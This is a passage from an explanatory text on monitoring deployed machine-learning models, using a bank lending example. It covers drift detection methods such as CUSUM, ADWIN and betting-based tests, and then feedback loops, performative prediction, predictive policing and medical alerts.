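which gives π = 0.2, double last year's figure. Old defaulters then count 2 times and old repayers 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 times, and the estimated default rate of granted loans is 10%. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) uses the same assumption to detect a change case by case without labels.

Unlabelled data can sometimes show that the label shift assumption is false. Under label shift, the new applications must be a mixture of the old defaulters' and old repayers' profiles. If the bank records many facts about each applicant, it may find that no mixture fits. A good fit doesn't confirm label shift, because input drift can produce the same applications. Often neither assumption is realistic. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of medical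 diagnosis, where an epidemic changes how common a disease is while mutations and partly effective drugs change its symptoms. A recession could similarly change both the number of defaulters and the kind of people who default.

The bank would need only about 160 labels (the outcomes of granted loans) to distinguish a default rate of 4.7% from one of 10%.

### Refused applicants

Statisticians call the missing labels of refused applicants a problem of *selective labels*: the system's own decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes.

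If the bank in the label-shift column waits for every loan to end, it will know that 7,200 of its 8,000 borrowers repaid and 800 defaulted, but not how many of the 2,000 people it refused would have repaid. Its decisions were right for 72% of applicants if all of those people would have repaid, and for 92% if all would have defaulted. This gap of 20 percentage points equals the share of applicants refused, and waiting longer or adding more applicants will not narrow it.

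Monitoring granted loans can therefore reveal that a lending rule has become too lenient, but not that it has become too strict. If the rule is too lenient, defaults rise and the bank eventually notices. If a faulty payroll feed halves some of the recorded salaries, the bank refuses many good applicants, its remaining borrowers are unusually safe, and its default rate falls, which a monitor would record as an improvement. The bank's other standard, on refusal rates for creditworthy men and women, is even harder to monitor, because the bank cannot count the creditworthy people among those it refused.

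One solution is to assume that refused applicants would have behaved like borrowers with the same recorded data. This fails if loan officers also use unrecorded impressions, and the bank can't use it here because it refuses everyone with a missed payment and so has no comparable borrowers. A more reliable method is to lend to a random sample of the people the rule would refuse. With about 92 such loans, the bank could estimate this group's default rate to within 10 percentage points (with 95% confidence, if the true rate is 60%). At that rate, about 55 of the 92 borrowers would default, so these labels would cost the bank money.

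### How many labelled cases are enough

Assume now that labels do arrive, and that a model with 90% accuracy has fallen to 85%. The bank tests whether accuracy still equals p₀ = 0.90, accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to p₁ = 0.85. The number of labelled cases is

n = [ (1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]².

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution cut-offs for a two-sided test at 5% and for 80% power. The square roots are 0.300 and 0.357, so the numerator is 0.588 + 0.301 = 0.889. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives about 316 cases.

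The difference is squared in the denominator, so small falls take many more cases to detect. A fall to 87.5%, half the size, takes about 1,200 cases. The formula also assumes that the 90% is known exactly. If the bank has to estimate it from an equally large earlier sample, it needs about 686 cases in each sample to detect the larger fall. A bank with thousands of loans has enough cases, and most of the delay in detection comes from waiting for the loans to run their course.

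False alarms are a bigger obstacle for a large system. If a bank tests a hundred statistics every day at the 5% level and nothing is wrong, it gets five false alarms a day on average. It could test each one at 0.05% instead, which keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to at most 5%. The sample needed to detect the fall from 90% to 85% then rises from 316 to about 723 cases, and the bank may still get around 18 false alarms a year.

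Repeatedly testing one growing dataset causes the same problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated random events with a known probability of 60% and recomputed an ordinary 90% lower confidence bound as the data came in. At any single sample size, the bound was wrong about 10% of the time, but the chance that it had been wrong at some point soon passed 10% and kept growing. A monitor checks its data continually, so it needs a method designed for continual checking.

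### CUSUM

The *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, dates from a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page, and factories have long used such charts to watch for defective products. It keeps one number, S, which starts at 0. After each labelled case it replaces S with

the larger of 0 and S + x − k,

where x is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The constant k lies between the normal error rate and the rate that the operator wants to catch. When S reaches a limit, the monitor raises an alarm.

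Suppose errors normally occur in 10% of cases and the bank wants to catch a rise to 15%, so it sets k = 0.125. An error adds 0.875 to S, and a correct answer takes away 0.125. Seven correct answers therefore cancel one error. If errors come more often than one case in eight, S tends to climb, and if they are rarer, it keeps falling back to 0. With a limit of 5, twelve errors within 56 cases are enough for an alarm, since 12 − 56 × 0.125 = 5. (The theoretically best k for telling these two rates apart is 0.1236, so 0.125 loses almost nothing.)

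After the rise to 15%, S gains 0.15 − 0.125 = 0.025 per case on average. Dividing the limit by this gain suggests a delay of 5/0.025 = 200 cases. That overstates it, because S cannot fall below 0 and a lucky run of correct answers sets it back only so far. The average delay from S = 0 is about 130 cases. Raising the limit has very different effects on delays and false alarms:

| Limit | Average delay after errors rise to 15% | Average gap between false alarms at 10% errors |
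|---|---|---|
| 5 | 130 cases | 800 cases |
| 10 | 320 cases | 12,000 cases |
| 15 | 520 cases | 140,000 cases |

Raising the limit by 5 adds about 200 cases to the delay, because S climbs at a steady average rate once errors are at 15%. At 10% errors S tends to fall, and it can reach the limit only if chance produces a long run with unusually many errors. The probability of such a run shrinks exponentially as the limit rises, so each step in the table multiplies the gap between false alarms by more than ten. A bank that learns the outcomes of 1,000 loans a month might choose a limit of 10. It would get about one false alarm a year and would detect the rise about ten days after the affected outcomes began to arrive.

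The bank could instead test separate batches of 316 cases. False alarms of a worsening would be about as rare as with a limit of 10, but the average delay would be about 410 cases rather than 320, partly because a change usually begins in the middle of a batch. Reynolds and Stoumbos reported in 1999 that a CUSUM on single pass-or-fail results detects changes substantially faster than the traditional charts for grouped samples. Crowder, in *An introduction to the Bernoulli CUSUM*, calls this type of CUSUM the quickest chart for detecting small increases in the share of defective items, and describes simple designs that signal after two, three or four failures within a moving window.

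All these figures hold only if the bank knows the normal error rate. If the bank believes the rate is 10% when it has always been 12%, S falls back much more slowly and false alarms become far more common.

### ADWIN

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, removed the need to specify a normal rate or guess how fast things change. Their method, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent results and adjusts its length:

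1. Add the newest result to the window.
2. Consider the ways to split the window into an older and a newer part, and compare the two averages.
3. If the averages differ by more than a limit, discard the oldest results and check again.
4. Otherwise, keep everything and let the window grow.

In the basic version, the limit for an older part of n₀ cases and a newer part of n₁ cases is

ε = √( (1/2m) · ln(4n/δ) ), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ and n = n₀ + n₁.

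Here δ is the permitted chance of a false cut at any one step. The window grows while conditions are stable, which makes its average more precise, and shrinks soon after a change. A model retrained on the window's contents therefore automatically stops using data from before the change.

ADWIN is more general than CUSUM but slower to detect a change. Suppose ADWIN's window holds 10,000 cases with an error rate of 10% when the rate jumps to 15%. With δ = 0.05, the basic limit falls below five percentage points after about 3,900 new cases. A refined version that accounts for how much the results vary needs about 1,500. CUSUM with a limit of 10 took 320, but the bank had to specify in advance what change to look for. ADWIN's guarantee against false cuts applies to each step separately, so false cuts can add up over years of operation.

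ADWIN can monitor any stream of bounded numbers, but it needs labels to monitor errors. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) calls this a major restriction on ADWIN and other early detectors, because labels are usually missing at the time of detection.

### Tests that stay valid at every moment

Newer methods limit the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. They treat monitoring as a series of bets. Suppose a gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 10%. Each error multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.944. At an error rate of exactly 10% the bet is fair, since 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 ≈ 1. At a lower rate the gambler loses money on average.

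A process like this stake, whose expected next value equals its present value, is a *martingale*. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c. A monitor that raises its alarm when the stake reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the true error rate is 15% from the start, the stake grows by about 1.2% per case and reaches 20 after roughly 250 cases.

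Podkopaev and Ramdas use this theory to ignore harmless changes. They care only about a rise in a model's *risk*, meaning its average loss on whatever measure the operator chooses. The procedure has three steps:

1. Before release, measure the risk on labelled cases that the model was not trained on, and compute an upper confidence bound U.
2. After release, update a lower confidence bound L on the average risk so far whenever labels arrive. L must be valid at all times at once, which the betting argument makes possible: it is the lowest risk that the bets have not yet ruled out.
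3. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U plus a tolerance chosen in advance.

If the risk never exceeds the old level by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ. The proof requires only that the loss is bounded and the cases are independent. It allows any kind of drift, including conditions that keep changing after release. Labels may arrive late, but the alarm will then be late too.

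This caution makes the test slow to detect small changes. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, with 1,000 held-out cases, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured risk, and the tolerance was 5 points. A model with a measured error rate of 10% would then trigger an alarm only once there was strong evidence that the rate exceeded 17.5%. The operator can set a lower tolerance, but the monitor will then raise alarms about smaller changes.

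A late change takes longer to detect because the gambler keeps losing while the model works well. After 1,000 cases at a 10% error rate, the stake has typically shrunk to about 1/50,000, and it must recover before it can reach 20. A rise to 15% at that point takes about 1,100 cases to detect instead of 250. The average risk since release also reacts slowly, because the good early results dilute the bad recent ones.

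The usual remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This gives up the lifetime guarantee, but if each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ cases. To guarantee an average of at least 12,000 cases, the gambler's stake has to reach 12,000 before an alarm is raised, which takes about 770 cases at a 15% error rate. CUSUM with a limit of 10 has the same false-alarm interval and takes 320 cases, but only if its assumptions about the error rate hold. The two methods are closely related, because S in CUSUM is essentially the logarithm of the most successful bet among those started at every earlier case. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another method with restarts to harmful drift, and finds that the expected delay is shorter when the loss increases more.

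### Conformal martingales

A *conformal test martingale* is a series of bets on how unusual each new case is, so it doesn't need a stated error rate. Suppose the bank knows how far the income forecast was from the true income for 99 past applicants. For a new applicant, the monitor computes the share of all 100 errors that are at least as large as the new one, with ties broken at random. This share, the *conformal p-value*, is about 0.045 if only four past errors are larger.

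If the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no betting strategy can expect to profit from them. If the forecast gets worse, low values become more common. A gambler who bets on low values might multiply the stake by 1.5 − p after each case, which is 1.455 for the case above and 0.6 for a p-value of 0.9. Ville's theorem again limits the chance that the stake ever becomes large by luck.

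Such a test reacts to any change, even a harmless one. If the bank starts to attract more people with steady salaries, the forecast errors shrink, high p-values become common, and a gambler who bets on high values wins enough to raise an alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) avoids many of these alarms by weighting the past cases. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. When it detects a change, a classifier learns to distinguish new applicants from old ones, and its output gives an estimate of how much more common each kind of applicant has become. If recent graduates are now three times as common, each past graduate counts three times in the p-value.

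If P(Y | X) is unchanged and the weights are accurate, the weighted p-values are again evenly spread and the monitor raises no alarm. Comparing the two martingales can also suggest the cause of an alarm. If only the main one raises an alarm, the likely cause is concept drift. If both do, *WATCH* attributes the alarm to input drift too extreme for the weights to correct. But a recession that changes both who applies and who defaults would also set off both, so this diagnosis is only a reasonable first guess. In tests with comparable false-alarm limits, the method detected concept drift over three times as fast as Podkopaev and Ramdas's lifetime test. It still needs labels, because the forecast error can't be calculated until the true income is known.

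Prinster and colleagues have corrected the guarantee once. Ville's theorem requires independent p-values, and the first four versions of the paper claimed this independence for a very wide range of changes. They later gave a counterexample with three observations and added the condition that a new case may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. Ordinary input drift satisfies this condition, so they report that their experiments are unaffected. A bank that tightened its advertising after three defaults in a row would violate it, because its new cases would depend on the order of earlier ones.

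### Monitoring without labels, on an assumption

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024), from J.P. Morgan's AI research group, adapts Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to cases like credit scoring, where labels come too late. The method trains a second model on old labelled data to predict the size of the main model's error on each input, then flags the cases where the predicted error is large.

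Suppose 10% of the old cases had large errors. The second model flagged 8% of all cases, made up of 6.4% that had large errors and 1.6% that didn't. After release, it flags 14%. If false flags still make up at most 1.6% of cases, at least 12.4% of the new cases have large errors, so the share has risen from 10%. The actual test also subtracts margins for chance, computed so that they hold at every moment.

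The proof assumes that false flags still make up at most 1.6%. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in realistic data, but nobody can check it in a running system without labels. For example, if the bank advertises to recent graduates, the second model may flag most of them, but they may repay reliably. The monitor would then raise a false alarm despite the theorem.

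The theorem also covers only false alarms, not missed deviations. If a recession makes borrowers riskier without changing their applications, the second model continues to flag 8% and the monitor raises no alarm, which is the unavoidable failure from the first example. In a more sensitive version of the test, which Amoukou and colleagues prefer in their experiments, the alarm condition amounts to a significant rise in the share of flagged cases. The method is therefore best understood as a monitor of input drift that concentrates on the inputs where the model used to do badly.

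### Combining a few labels with many guesses

When labels are expensive but obtainable, *prediction-powered* methods use a second model's predictions for all cases and correct them with a small labelled sample. The bank can't find out early whether a borrower will default, but it can check an applicant's true income with the employer. Suppose its standard limits the share of income forecasts that are off by more than 10%. A second model predicts that 12% of 10,000 recent forecasts are off by more than that. The bank checks 400 of them, chosen at random. The second model's predictions put the share among those 400 at 11%, but the true figure is 14%. The predictions were three points too low, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 12 + 3 = 15%.

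The correction removes the bias even if the guesses are poor, and good guesses make the estimate more precise. If the second model was wrong on about 7% of the 400, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the 400 checks alone. The bank would need about 40% fewer checks for the same precision. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this approach to continuous monitoring, with a test for excess risk that limits the probability of a false alarm.

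The correction works only if the labelled cases are a random sample. The bank can obtain such a sample for incomes, because an employer can confirm a refused applicant's salary as easily as a borrower's.

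## Mathematical results on systems that react to their own measurements

When an alarm leads to a correction, the correction changes the next measurement, which determines the next correction. The bank has a *feedback loop*, in which a system's output changes what it later measures or learns from. Such a loop can turn a small deviation into a large one even if every measurement is accurate.

### Gain and delay

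Engineers use *control theory*, the mathematics of feedback loops, to design devices such as thermostats and cruise controls. Four of its terms apply directly to the bank. The *set point* is the value that the system should keep, say a default rate of 4% on granted loans. The *error* is the measured value minus the set point. The *gain*, k, is the size of the correction as a multiple of the measured error. The *delay* is the age of the measurement when the bank acts on it. (The bank's figures are invented here too.)

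Suppose the default rate has risen to 5%, so the error is one percentage point, and the bank adjusts its lending rule every quarter. With a gain of 0.5, it tightens the rule by enough to lower the default rate by half a point. If the bank learned about defaults immediately, the error would develop as follows:

next error = error − k × error = (1 − k) × error.

The error shrinks toward zero if 1 − k is between −1 and 1, which means the gain k is between 0 and 2. A gain of 1 removes the error in one step. A gain of 1.2 overshoots, but each overshoot is a fifth of the previous error. With a gain above 2, each overshoot is larger than the previous error.

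Now suppose the bank's figures are a quarter old. The correction depends on the previous error:

next error = error − k × previous error.

The bank now keeps tightening for a quarter after the default rate has come down. This loop settles only for k between 0 and 1, so a gain of 1.2 no longer works. The table gives the error in percentage points, starting when the default rate first reaches 5%:

| Quarter | k = 1.2, no delay | k = 1.2, one-quarter delay | k = 0.5, one-quarter delay |
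|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −0.01 | −1.40 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −1.16 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.52 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 1.91 | −0.13 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 1.29 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −1.01 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.00 | −2.55 | 0.06 |

In the middle column, the swings grow by about 10% a quarter. The bank alternates between lending too freely and refusing too many people, although the original problem was a single rise of one point.

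Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, restates a general result by Levin and Kuruklis. For a delay of d periods, the error dies out if and only if

0 < k < 2 cos( dπ / (2d + 1) ).

The upper limit is 2 without a delay, 1 with a delay of one period, 0.62 with two and 0.45 with three.

### Late labels limit the size of corrections

Suppose the bank adjusts its rule every month but waits for each one-year loan to end. The delay is then 12 periods, and the formula gives a maximum gain of about 0.13. At that limit the default rate would swing up and down indefinitely. The largest gain that removes the error without overshoot is about 0.03, so the bank should correct only about 3% of the measured error each month.

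Adjusting more often doesn't remove this limit. When the delay is long, the corrections the bank makes before it can measure the effect of the first one must total less than roughly one and a half times the error, whether it makes them in twelve small steps or one large one. To correct faster, the bank needs earlier information, such as missed payments in the first three months.

The bank also has to know how strongly its rule affects defaults. Suppose it believes that lowering its risk limit by one point cuts the default rate by 0.5 points, but the true effect is 0.8 points. If it aims for a gain of 0.8, the actual gain is 0.8 × 0.8/0.5 = 1.28. With a one-quarter delay, the loop would be stable at the intended gain but is unstable at the actual one.

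Software engineers have the same problem on a shorter timescale. Mahdavi Hezavehi describes two methods for choosing adaptations, both of which count the time between triggering a change and observing its effect as a disadvantage of the change.

### Dead bands, cooling-off periods and competing loops

A *dead band* is a range around the set point in which the system takes no action, so that it doesn't correct for random variation. If the bank grants 1,000 loans a quarter and the true default rate is always 4%, the measured rate still has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. With a dead band of 1.2 points either side, the bank would react to random variation in only about one of every twenty quarters. However, a real error of one point could persist for years. A dead band also doesn't fix an excessive gain, because the loop overreacts as before once the error leaves the band.

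During a *cooling-off period*, the system makes no further correction until it can measure the effect of the last one. If the bank in the middle column of the table acted only every second quarter, each correction would use an error that already included the previous correction. With a gain of 1.2, the errors would be 1, 1, −0.2, −0.2, 0.04, and the loop would settle. But if a recession began just after a correction, the bank would have to wait before responding. It could instead model the corrections still in progress and subtract their expected effect from the measured error. Control engineers call this a Smith predictor, and its success depends on the model's accuracy.

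Two loops that are each stable alone can be unstable together. Suppose one program adjusts the default predictor and another adjusts the lending threshold. Each aims for a default rate of 4%, uses figures that are a quarter old, and has a gain of 0.6. Either program would settle if it ran alone, but their combined gain is 1.2, so the default rate swings more and more widely, as in the middle column. To prevent this, the bank can lower both gains, let only one program act at a time, or record all pending corrections in the shared knowledge of its MAPE-K loop.

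The loops may also have different targets. If the second program targets an approval rate that the bank can reach only with a default rate of 6%, and the two loops are equally strong with low gains, the default rate settles at 5%. Both loops then report an error permanently, and each keeps counteracting the other's adjustments.

### Retraining as a feedback loop

Automatic retraining is also a correction, and it forms a loop whenever a model's predictions affect the data used to train the next model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges applicants more interest if it predicts a high risk of default. The extra interest makes default more likely, so the prediction helps make itself true. The paper calls such predictions *performative*.

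In their framework, θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of the data after the model's release. Each retraining finds the model with the lowest average loss on the data produced under the previous one. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on its own data returns the same model. Whether repeated retraining reaches such a model depends on three quantities:

- *Sensitivity*, ε, limits how strongly the model affects the data. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε. The distance between distributions is the average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
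- *Smoothness*, β, limits how strongly the data affect the fit. If a data point moves by one unit, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most β. (The full definition sets the same limit for changes in the parameters.)
- *Strong convexity*, γ, means that the loss curves upwards at least as much as the parabola γθ²/2, so a change of one unit in the slope moves the best-fitting model by at most 1/γ.

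If two models differ by one unit, their data therefore differ by at most ε, the slopes differ by at most εβ, and the retrained models differ by at most εβ/γ. If this number is below 1, every retraining brings the models closer together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining then converges to a single stable model. The condition is

ε < γ/β.

They also show that each assumption is necessary for a general guarantee by giving examples in which retraining never settles when that assumption fails. This version of the theorem assumes unlimited data at each step. With finite samples, their proof requires ε < γ/(2β) and enough data at every retraining.

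### A worked case

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses a video platform as an example. The platform predicts how long people will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them for longer. Suppose the average watch time in minutes is

10 + a × prediction.

Each retraining sets the new prediction to the average watch time under the old one. If a = 0.5 and the first prediction is 0, the next ones are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75. They approach 20, which is stable because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. If a = 1.2, the predictions are 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and 74.4, and keep growing.

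The theorem gives the same answer. The squared loss, (prediction − outcome)², has β = γ = 2, and changing the prediction by one minute changes the watch time by *a* minutes. Retraining therefore converges if *a* lies between −1 and 1. In control theory terms, retraining has a gain of 1 − *a*. With *a* = 0.5, the gain is 0.5, which is safe without a delay. With *a* = 1.2, the gain is −0.2, so each correction moves the prediction further from the stable point. That point would be −50 minutes, which is impossible.

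Some predictions change the outcome in a way that makes them wrong. If an app forecasts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to that route and cause a jam. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 0 leads to an outcome of 1, so the retrained model predicts 1, which leads to an outcome of 0. With repeated retraining, the model alternates between the two predictions forever, and each prediction is wrong by the maximum amount.

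How often to release a new model depends on how strongly the model influences its own data. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares releasing an updated model after every new data point with collecting more data between releases. Frequent releases work particularly well when the model has little influence on its data. When the influence is strong, waiting leads to faster convergence, much as a cooling-off period helps in the bank's loop.

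### A stable model can be a bad one

Suppose the bank sets interest based on predicted default rates, and the interest makes a group's actual default rate 4% plus 0.6 times the predicted rate. Retraining converges to a prediction of 10%, since 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10. That prediction is perfectly accurate, so an accuracy monitor would raise no alarm, even though the bank's interest charges cause six of the ten percentage points.

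Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data collected at a stable point never contradict the model. The bank can check that a model is stable by retraining it once, but it generally has to release another model to find out whether that model would produce better data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, notes that there may also be several stable points. The result of retraining can therefore depend on the first model.

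Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest average loss on the data that result from its own release. They prove that stable and optimal models lie within a certain distance of each other. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this distance can be too large for the result to be useful, and gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst possible model.

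Their formula fits an online shop that chooses how strongly to promote a product, on a scale θ from 0 to 1. Promotion creates a demand of 0.75θ, the shop's revenue is θ times the demand, and promotion costs θ²/2. If the shop treats the current demand as fixed, its calculated profit is highest when θ equals that demand. Each retraining therefore cuts θ to 75% of its previous value, from 1 to 0.75 to 0.56 and so on toward 0. Each cut raises the profit calculated from the latest demand, but the actual profit also falls toward 0. If the shop had kept θ at 1, it would have earned 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 every time.

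Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. The shop first tries several levels of promotion to estimate how demand responds, then chooses the best level given that response. This requires experiments on customers and rewards a model for changing people's behaviour. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call changing behaviour in this way "steering" and distinguish it from learning, in which a model improves by predicting existing behaviour better.

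### Retraining under strong feedback

Until recently, most convergence results required the model's influence to be small. When the influence is larger, a common remedy is to change the model less at each update. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes retraining with an added penalty that slows the process and prevents large jumps between versions.

Smaller steps fix only one of the two kinds of divergence. Suppose the video platform moves its prediction only halfway to the new average each time. If a = −1.2, full retraining overshoots by more each time, but half steps converge quickly to about 4.5 minutes. If a = 1.2, the predictions still grow without limit, because the corrections go in the wrong direction and smaller ones only slow the growth.

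Hardt uses a penalty on large predictions, not on large changes. If its strength is δ, retraining gives

new prediction = (10 + a × old prediction) / (1 + δ).

With a = 1.2 and δ = 1, the predictions are 5, 8, 9.8, approaching 12.5. This limit is far too low, since people then watch for 10 + 1.2 × 12.5 = 25 minutes. But if a is the same for every video, the penalty shrinks all predictions by the same proportion, so the ranking is correct. Hardt proves that however strong the platform's positive influence is, retraining with a large enough penalty converges to the ranking by each video's own appeal, which he calls the *stable signal*. Even if 90% of a click comes from a video's position and 10% from its quality, such retraining should eventually rank videos by quality.

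The platform can use the same formula to measure its own influence, the feedback strength a, from three successive models, provided that nothing else changes in the meantime. If the initial prediction is 0, the first two changes are 5 and 3. Their ratio is 0.6, and multiplying it by 1 + δ = 2 gives a = 1.2.

Hardt makes the strong assumption that the outcome is the sum of a stable signal and the model's influence. The ranking can also be wrong if the influence varies between videos. Suppose two videos would each get 10 minutes without promotion, but a is 0.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second. Without a penalty, their predictions converge to 20 and 12.5, so the platform ranks the first above the second although they are equally good. If outside conditions keep changing, retraining may never settle, but the first model's influence can still fade.

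The theory also covers language models trained partly on text from earlier versions. If 10% of the data for each new version is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by 10% each round and halves in about seven rounds. If developers keep all the old data and add new data in the same proportions, the gap shrinks much more slowly. After many rounds, halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. These figures assume unlimited data and perfect training, so they exclude the sampling errors that can accumulate in practice.

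### Runaway loops in predictive policing

A model that determines which events get recorded can also create a feedback loop, even if it doesn't change anyone's behaviour. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that sends police to areas where earlier patrols found crime. It models the software with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas.

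1. Each day, the police draw a ball, patrol the area with that colour, and put the ball back.
2. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.
3. The share of each colour is the software's estimate of where crime occurs, and it determines the next day's chances.

If both areas have the same crime rate, their shares of patrols settle at a random value that depends on the initial balls and early luck, when they should be equal. Ensign and colleagues prove that if the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, B's share tends to 100%, when it should be 52%. B gets slightly more balls per patrol, which brings it more patrols, and those bring it still more balls.

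Simulations using estimated drug use and police records from Oakland, California, divided patrols between the two areas with the most recorded incidents. Based on the drug use estimates, the area with the most incidents should have received 56.7% of these patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share converged to 100%.

Crimes reported by residents reduce the problem, because reports also come from areas without patrols. If reports and discoveries count equally, the busiest Oakland area gets about 60% of patrols in the long run under the paper's formula. That is much closer to 56.7%, but this result assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere.

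Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discoveries. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police keep each crime discovered in A with probability 10% and each one discovered in B with probability 90%. The chance of adding a ball is then 0.9 × 0.1 × A's crime rate for A and 0.1 × 0.9 × B's crime rate for B. The effect of the patrols cancels out, and in simulations the shares approached the correct values. The remedy also worked with PredPol, a commercial system, without changes to the software, although its predictions remained noisy. The remedy may fail if the police discover crimes more easily in some areas than in others.

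Ensign and colleagues expect similar loops in hiring and lending, where the system learns only about the people it selected. If a bank's model underestimates how likely a group is to repay, the bank lends to few people in that group and collects little evidence that could correct the mistake.

### When a successful alert looks like a mistake

In medicine, a prediction is often useful because it leads someone to prevent the outcome. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to have a complication after surgery. Without treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 36 of the others would have one. Doctors then treat the flagged patients and prevent three quarters of their complications, so only 10 occur.

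The model is as accurate as before and has prevented 30 complications, but it scores much worse on the usual measures. The share of alerts followed by a complication has dropped from 40% to 10%, and the share of all complications that the model flagged from 53% to 22%. A monitor of either measure would raise an alarm.

An automatic correction would do harm here. A model retrained on the new data would estimate these patients' risk at 10%. If the hospital flags patients above 20%, doctors would no longer get alerts for these patients and would stop treating them, and complications would return to 40%. The next retraining would restore the alerts, and the hospital would alternate between good and bad care, as in the extreme example from Perdomo and colleagues.

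The simplest remedy is to monitor only untreated patients, since treatment didn't change their outcomes. Jean Feng and colleagues explain in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding medical interventions* (2022) why this can mislead. Untreated patients are mostly those with low predicted risks, and doctors also use information that the model lacks when choosing whom to treat. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 40% risk of a complication for a group of 100 flagged patients, and doctors treat all but the 20 who look healthiest. If 4 of those 20 have the complication, the observed risk is 20%, and the model appears to be wrong.

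Feng and colleagues show that monitoring untreated patients can still work under either of two assumptions, as long as the monitor compares patients with similar characteristics:

- Among patients with the same recorded data, the choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have had the complication.
- Doctors' choices distort the untreated group by a constant amount. The 20% in the example is then too low as an estimate of risk, but a change from 20% to 30% still indicates that something has happened.

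One version of the CUSUM chart, which recalculates its alarm limits over time, is designed to monitor medical models whose predictions affect treatment. Simulations show that doctors' excessive trust in a model can delay detection. If doctors treat 98 of every 100 flagged patients, only the two untreated patients provide data the monitor can use.

A hospital could avoid both assumptions by withholding alerts for a random sample of flagged patients, just as the bank could lend to a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse. But if treatment would have lowered their risk from 40% to 10%, about 30 of every 100 patients in the sample would suffer an avoidable complication, which a hospital could rarely justify.

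### How well control theory fits software

The results on gain and delay assume that the designer knows how a correction changes the measurement. An engineer can often derive this for a motor from the laws of physics, but nobody has such equations for a bank's loan system. Many corrective actions are also all-or-nothing. The bank can tighten a threshold by half a point, but it either restores an old model or doesn't. If one default predictor leads to a default rate of 3% and another to 5%, a loop that aims for exactly 4% by switching between them will switch forever.

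In *Fancy Some Chips for Your TeaStore?*, Gallone, Bliudze and colleagues (2025) try to adapt control theory to software with Chips, a language for modelling systems with many components. Their example is a web shop that should answer users within a given time. They follow six steps from earlier work: identify the goal, identify the settings that a program can change (the "knobs"), model the system, design the controller, build it in, and test the result. The knobs include on-off switches, such as whether to resize images, and choices from a list, such as the method of logging in. For their experiment, they chose the size of the cache, a knob with many possible values. The cache stores images locally so that the server doesn't have to fetch them from the database.

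A finely adjustable knob is a sensible answer to the problem of all-or-nothing actions. The bank could likewise send 50% of applications to each of its two predictors and reach a default rate of about 4%. But Gallone and colleagues needed many simplifications to make their model workable. Their shop has a single user, who always waits for an answer and never disconnects. The server never fails, and no data are lost in transit. They say these assumptions let them study one part of the system by itself, and that controlling another part would need different ones. The method therefore shows how to build a controller for a well-defined part of a system, but it gives no guarantee for a complete system under real conditions.

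Other systems choose from a list of available changes instead of using a single controlling equation. Mahdavi Hezavehi describes several that predict the result of each change with a probabilistic model and keep only the changes that meet the requirements. Researchers have tried this on an unmanned underwater vehicle and a sensor network. Another method compares options by their total benefit over a future period, so it can account for changes that take time to work. These methods easily handle all-or-nothing actions, but they depend on an accurate model, which the bank lacks for applicants it has never accepted.

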